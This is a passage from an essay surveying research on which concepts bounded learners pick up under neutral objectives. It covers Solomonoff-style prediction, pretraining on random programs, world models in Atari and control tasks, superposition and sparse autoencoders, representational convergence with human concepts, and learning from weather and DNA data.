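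Neither study could show whether a learner without needs would track the same variables as people in the first place, because every volunteer has human senses and a lifetime of human interests. Testing that requires learners that nobody has told what matters.

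## What limited learners pick up when nothing tells them what matters

Nobody runs a bounded form of Solomonoff induction at a useful scale, so the evidence has to come from neural networks. A network is a limited learner because it has a fixed number of adjustable weights and does a limited amount of computation for each prediction. Most large networks learn by minimising log loss, which is a neutral score. Researchers disagree about whether they also have anything like a preference for short programs.

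### Are neural networks a fair stand-in?

A network trained on sequences from many sources isn't told which source produced the sequence it is reading. To keep its average log loss low, it has to give more weight to the sources that fit the sequence so far, as a mixture does. If the sources are random programs, perfect training would produce a bounded version of Solomonoff induction. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) proposes that transformers, the networks behind most language models, approximate this method. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that real training falls short of the ideal, even with abundant data, because capacity is limited and optimisation is imperfect.

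Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the comparison between language models and Solomonoff induction. They argue that minimising log loss on text makes a model match the statistics of that text, and that nothing in this objective weights programs by length. More computing power improves the match but doesn't change the objective.

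The test used sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2 from 177,591 simple programs, such as repeating patterns and rules that calculate each digit from the previous one or two. The benchmark was a counting rule that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this rule a weight of 10% can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, the best of 26 language models was 4.5 bits behind, the median was 36.5 and the worst was 128. Over 256 digits, the gap kept growing for some models but levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the best three, as it would for a mixture that gave the counting rule a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192.

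The test is somewhat unfair to the models. Some ran at very low precision, down to 1.9 bits per weight, and a model trained on internet text could reasonably predict something other than another 0, 1 or 2. In a separate experiment, Zenil and colleagues gave several predictors 16 bits from each of 48 hidden rules and scored them on the next 64. A small transformer got 54% right and a length-weighted mixture of programs got 65%. A mixture that weighted all the compatible programs equally got 75%, so the advantage over the transformer came from having a list of suitable programs, not from preferring short ones.

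Zenil and colleagues are probably right that language models don't have the universal prior, at least not on any machine somebody would choose in advance. This has limited bearing on the 2015 worry, because the argument about budgets requires only a limited learner with a neutral score, and networks meet that description. Researchers have to train networks on programs to see what a simplicity prior adds.

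### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, generated random programs for a machine with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output. Each network saw 64 million sequences of at most 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted better, and longer programs were harder to predict. This training made the transformers slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string. The researchers did not use natural text, and they noted that random programs, unlike human writing, may have nothing to do with the tasks people want done.

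*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) trained transformers on about 20 million sequences generated by neural networks with random weights, each of which transformed the output of earlier ones. Bloem then tested the transformers on real data from Wikipedia, a German book and computer code, none of which they had seen. They predicted the text much better than random guessing, which scores 8 bits per character. They also beat a simple model that predicts each character from up to five before it, using statistics from the same passage. Larger transformers did better still. But the transformers did worse than the simple model on most of the artificial tests, and failed one in which six random bits are followed by the same six in reverse.

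The knowledge that transfers in these experiments is very general. A network can learn from random data that a character which was common early in a passage will probably be common later, but it can't learn which characters English uses. When Bloem then trained the network on Wikipedia or the Linux source code, it reached about the same final loss as a network trained from scratch, but around a million sequences sooner. This comparison doesn't count the 20 million artificial sequences the network was trained on first.

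Most random programs produce little worth learning. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) therefore had a second network choose the programs a learner trained on. The second network earned a reward when a program's output pushed the learner further in the direction it had recently been improving, an idea close to Schmidhuber's compression progress. The learner's loss on text, images, speech and DNA fell along a power law as computing increased, although it trained on none of them. Learners that drew programs from a fixed simplicity prior improved far more slowly. Among 164 million programs drawn from that prior, the only recognisable mathematical sequences were arithmetic ones such as 1, 3, 5, 7. The second network found Fibonacci numbers and geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences within 512 rounds of training.

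This is the most direct evidence for bootstrapping so far, because both learners had the same programs available and only one had a growing measure of what was worth studying. The experiment was small, with networks below 25 million weights. Cowsik and colleagues also influenced it by picking the reward after trying several and by tuning the settings on web text and DNA. Artificial sentences from hand-written grammars gave better results on text and code, but worse results on images, music and speech.

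Cowsik and colleagues distinguish structure that many sources share, such as copying and nesting, from "contingent information", meaning facts about a particular world. They say a learner can get contingent information only from the world it describes. Information about snakes and chairs is contingent in this sense.

### How much a head start is worth

One can measure the value of the general structure by how much real data it saves. Cowsik and colleagues trained networks on photographs and sound recordings, starting either from random weights or from a network that had been through self-play. The networks that started from self-play needed 28% fewer tokens (the units of data a network reads) for the photographs and 35% fewer for the recordings. By the end of training, the difference in loss between the two groups had narrowed considerably.

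Larger claims have not held up so well. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported up to 6% lower perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) in language models trained first on grids of cells that change according to random rules. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reproduced one of these experiments and found a gain of 5.4%. Changing the scale of some of the random starting weights then improved the model trained without grids by 9%, and training on grids first no longer made a difference.

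Stern and colleagues went on to compare text alone with text preceded by artificial data, including the grids and strings of nested brackets.

| How the artificial data entered training | Effect on predicting text |
|---|---|
| in addition to 50 or 100 million tokens of text | an improvement |
| in addition to a billion tokens of text | no improvement over the best ordinary model |
| in place of repeated passes over the same 100 million tokens | worse |
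| in place of some of a plentiful supply of text | no significant improvement |
| for 1% of training in a larger model with 50 billion tokens | no improvement |

Even when text was scarce, training on it again was a better use of computing than training on any of the artificial data. Stern and colleagues also found that models began to lose what they had learned from artificial data as soon as they started training on text. Mixing some artificial data into every batch prevented this but did not clearly improve text prediction.

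So general structure gives a learner a head start that disappears somewhere between 100 million and a billion tokens of text. It has almost no effect on which concepts a learner with plenty of data ends up with. Those concepts come from the data, so it matters how the learner divides its budget.

### Agents that reconstruct every pixel

Video games are a good test of this because the score shows what matters, regardless of what fills the screen. Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, by reconstructing every pixel. Others learn to predict only rewards and values.

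In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used the first method and described its weakness. Their network compressed each frame into a short list of numbers without any information about the task. In a shooting game, it reproduced detailed brick patterns on the side walls, which were irrelevant to survival. In a racing game, it failed to reproduce the road tiles that the car earned points by driving over.

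Small objects are most at risk of being left out. An object two pixels square fills 1/2,500 of a 100-by-100 image, so a network that omits it loses almost nothing on a pixel score. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) trained agents inside learned copies of Atari games. In two of the games, the bullets were so small that they tended to disappear. In *Dreaming*, Okada and Taniguchi (2021) called this problem "object vanishing". They removed the image-reconstruction part of a leading agent and got better scores on five difficult robotics tasks.

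Irrelevant things can also take up a limited learner's capacity. Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, built an environment with an intricate background that was predictable but useless for choosing actions. Leading agents that reconstruct images, including DreamerV3, did poorly there. To fix this, they weighted the reconstruction loss by what mattered to the agent's decisions, which is an importance metric derived from reward.

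*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) introduced MuZero, whose world model is trained to predict only the reward, the value of a position and the move that a search would select. Its internal state doesn't have to resemble the screen. This is the practical counterpart of value equivalence. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was about 20 times that of a human player, a record at the time, and it matched the best programs at chess and Go.

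MuZero scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which a player must do many things correctly before scoring at all. A learner that models only what affects reward gets no outside signal about what to model until it finds some reward. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) faced a related problem in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, where they trained a version of MuZero on only about two hours of play per game. One of their several additions trained the model to predict its own internal description of the next frame. Although this objective doesn't refer to reward, removing it more than halved the average score.

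Later results favour neutral prediction more than the early failures would suggest. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Performance fell much more when they stopped the reconstruction loss from shaping the agent's representation than when they stopped the reward and value predictions from doing so. In most of these environments, whatever helps the agent predict the image also helps it act. However, these are mostly games and simulators, whose designers seldom include things that don't matter.

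Better image models also lose less detail. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, compared their world model with an earlier one that sometimes turned an enemy into a reward and back again between frames. Their model kept such details consistent, and an agent trained inside it scored 1.46 times the human level on average, compared with about 1.05 times for one trained inside the earlier model. This fits the view that the objection weakens as the budget grows.

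Limited learners probably miss some things because their score counts pixels, rather than because it is neutral about what matters. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) drops image reconstruction and trains the agent's internal features to be informative without duplicating one another. It reports large gains on tasks in which the important objects are tiny. Nobody told the agent which objects were important, although it still learned to predict reward. The choice among neutral scores therefore matters too, and log loss on raw pixels is about the least favourable one for learning about small objects.

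### Frequency as the importance metric

Language models also have limited capacity, and researchers can look inside them to see how they use it. A model represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers, but it appears to track far more features than that. It can do so by giving features overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Overlaps cause errors when two features are active together, so superposition works best for features that are rarely active.

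Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in tiny networks that had to squeeze a list of features x into fewer numbers and then recover it as x′. The loss was

Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is an importance that the researchers assigned to feature i. With five features and room for two numbers, a network whose features were always active stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five with some interference. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out the best allocation in a similar model. The most important features get a dimension each, less important ones share, and the least important get nothing.

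In these toy models, researchers set each feature's importance by hand. A real language model has only log loss, so a feature's importance is the number of bits it saves when active, multiplied by how often it is active. Frequency strongly affects what models know. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted how many training documents were relevant to each question in a trivia test. As the number rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of a model with 176 billion weights rose from about 25% to over 55%.

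In their *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) directly measured how text competes for room in a model. They trained models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how many bits of fact there were to learn. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the models stored about a twentieth as much of the useful material, even though they saw each useful fact 100 times in both cases. Adding a marker to the start of every useful passage recovered most of the loss. The models weren't told what the marker meant, but learned from an entirely neutral score that marked passages were worth remembering. This is a modest but real case of a learner building an importance metric, though the metric favoured text whose facts recur and would have done so whatever the facts were about.

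Sparse autoencoders show how frequency affects which concepts a limited learner picks up. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a language model's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own feature. A concept had an even chance of getting one when its frequency in the data was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working features, so a concept needed to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of around a billion working features for the same chance.

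That threshold is a property of the dictionary more than of the language model. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but only about 60% of them had a feature in the largest dictionary. A sparse autoencoder is itself a limited learner with a neutral score. It learns from another network's activity and neglects what is rare there. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) distinguishes networks that represent only the most common features from those that represent nearly all features with some interference. The language models it examined belong to the second group. Rare concepts in a large model may therefore be noisy rather than absent, which is a milder failure than the one in the garden.

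Even after a model learns a concept, people may have trouble finding it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, different runs shared only 30% of them. Google DeepMind researchers reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) that a simple classifier trained on a language model's raw activity could detect harmful intent in users' requests almost perfectly, including in unfamiliar kinds of request. Classifiers limited to the autoencoder's features did worse. The language model had the concept, and people could find it by supplying labels, but the autoencoder, which was trained without labels, had not isolated it.

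### Do different networks arrive at human concepts?

If the world's structure determines which concepts are good, networks with different designs and data should organise things in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they do. Huh and colleagues gave about a thousand pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared which items each model placed closest together. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. The best score was only about 0.16 out of 1, which means that a picture and its caption shared on average about 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. By chance they would have shared about 0.1 neighbours.

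Later tests support part of the claim. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns to translate between the internal codes of different text models without any matched pairs of texts. The translations were often close to the true codes, which is possible only if the models arrange meanings in similar ways. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when there is no real similarity. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent similarity in overall structure, but the similarity in which items are neighbours remained.

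Two networks could agree with each other and both differ from people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compares language models with people, using classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. Groups formed from the models' internal codes for the words matched the human categories well above chance. The models were much worse at capturing how typical each item is of its category, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

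Shani and colleagues also scored both sets of categories on a combined measure of the bits needed to say which category an item is in and the variation within each category. The models' groups did better, and the researchers concluded that models compress harder while people keep distinctions that are useful in other ways. That would fit the 2015 worry, since human categories would be efficient only once one counts what people use them for. But the comparison favours the models, because the method that produced their groups works by reducing the variation within each group, which is half of the score. The result shows that human categories aren't the best compression of a model's word codes, and perhaps nobody should have expected them to be.

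Work on objects also gives mixed results. Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, asked models 4.7 million times which of three objects, from a set of 1,854, was the odd one out. They derived 66 dimensions from the answers that explain the models' choices. Many were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food, and they resembled the dimensions behind human choices. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the same method to networks trained only to classify images. Those networks relied much more on visual properties such as texture and shape, whereas people relied mainly on what things are and what they are for.

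An earlier comparison suggests why the two results differ. In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023), Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found that a vision model's size and architecture had almost no effect on how well its odd-one-out choices matched people's. The training data and objective mattered much more. If the world's structure alone led networks to human concepts, we would expect larger networks to match people better.

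### Data that people have already chosen

All of this evidence on human concepts has the same weakness, because the models learned from text or photographs, and both already contain an importance metric. People photograph faces, meals and pets, and seldom the patch of wall beside them. The test questions are also selective, because the 1,854 objects have familiar English names. A neutral learner's success with such material therefore doesn't resolve the 2015 worry.

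To test what a limited learner picks up when people haven't selected its data, researchers could place cameras, microphones and other instruments at random locations, leave them running for years, and train a large predictor on everything with a score that counts all bits equally. Before looking inside the model, they would choose pairs of distinctions that show equally clearly in the data but differ in how much people care about them, such as snake versus stick and one kind of twig versus another. They would then check how well the model predicted each distinction, whether a simple classifier could read it from the model's internal activity, and how many labelled examples the classifier needed. Comparing the results with those from a model of the same size trained on video that people had chosen to film would show how much selection had contributed. Repeating the experiment at several sizes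 would show whether larger models learn the distinctions that smaller ones neglect.

Nobody has done this, but a few projects come close in some respects. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Orhan and Lake trained networks on 200 hours of unlabelled video from a camera on one child's head. On average, the best network performed about 70% as well on visual tests as a strong model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects. This is encouraging for neutral learners, given how little data there was. But human interests had already shaped the data, because the child's head turns towards whatever interests the child, and nearly everything in a home is there because somebody wanted it.

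A camera fixed to a car is less selective, since it films whatever is in front. Wayve trained *GAIA-1* (2023) to predict driving video, using 4,700 hours of recordings from London. It still rebalanced the recordings by location, weather and driving behaviour, so that the training data would include enough of the less common situations.

Weather data comes closer to having no people in it. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned to predict the state of the atmosphere from decades of reconstructed observations. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained sparse autoencoders on its internal activity and found features for tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers and the extent of sea ice. When they altered the cyclone feature, the hurricanes in the forecast changed in physically sensible ways. Hurricanes matter a great deal to people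 on a coast, but nobody had labelled them for GraphCast. A hurricane also affects wind, rain and pressure over a huge area, so representing it would help a learner predict the weather even if nothing marked hurricanes as important. The training was not entirely neutral, though, because GraphCast's developers gave errors in temperature near the ground ten times the weight of errors in wind near the ground.

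DNA is another kind of data that nobody wrote. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to predict the next letter in about nine trillion letters of genetic sequence. The model learned features for the parts of genes, and it could tell many harmful human mutations from harmless ones without being trained to do so. This was possible because organisms with harmful mutations leave fewer descendants, so those mutations are rare in surviving sequences. Natural selection had in effect filtered the data by what keeps an organism alive. The researchers also counted errors in repetitive DNA, which is plentiful and easy to predict, at a tenth of the normal weight.

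Rare events are still the hardest case for a learner of this kind. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed every storm of Category 3 or above from a weather model's training data. The model then forecast Category 5 storms as weaker ones. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there from what it had learned elsewhere. It had learned a concept of a severe storm that applied across oceans, but only when its training data included some severe storms.
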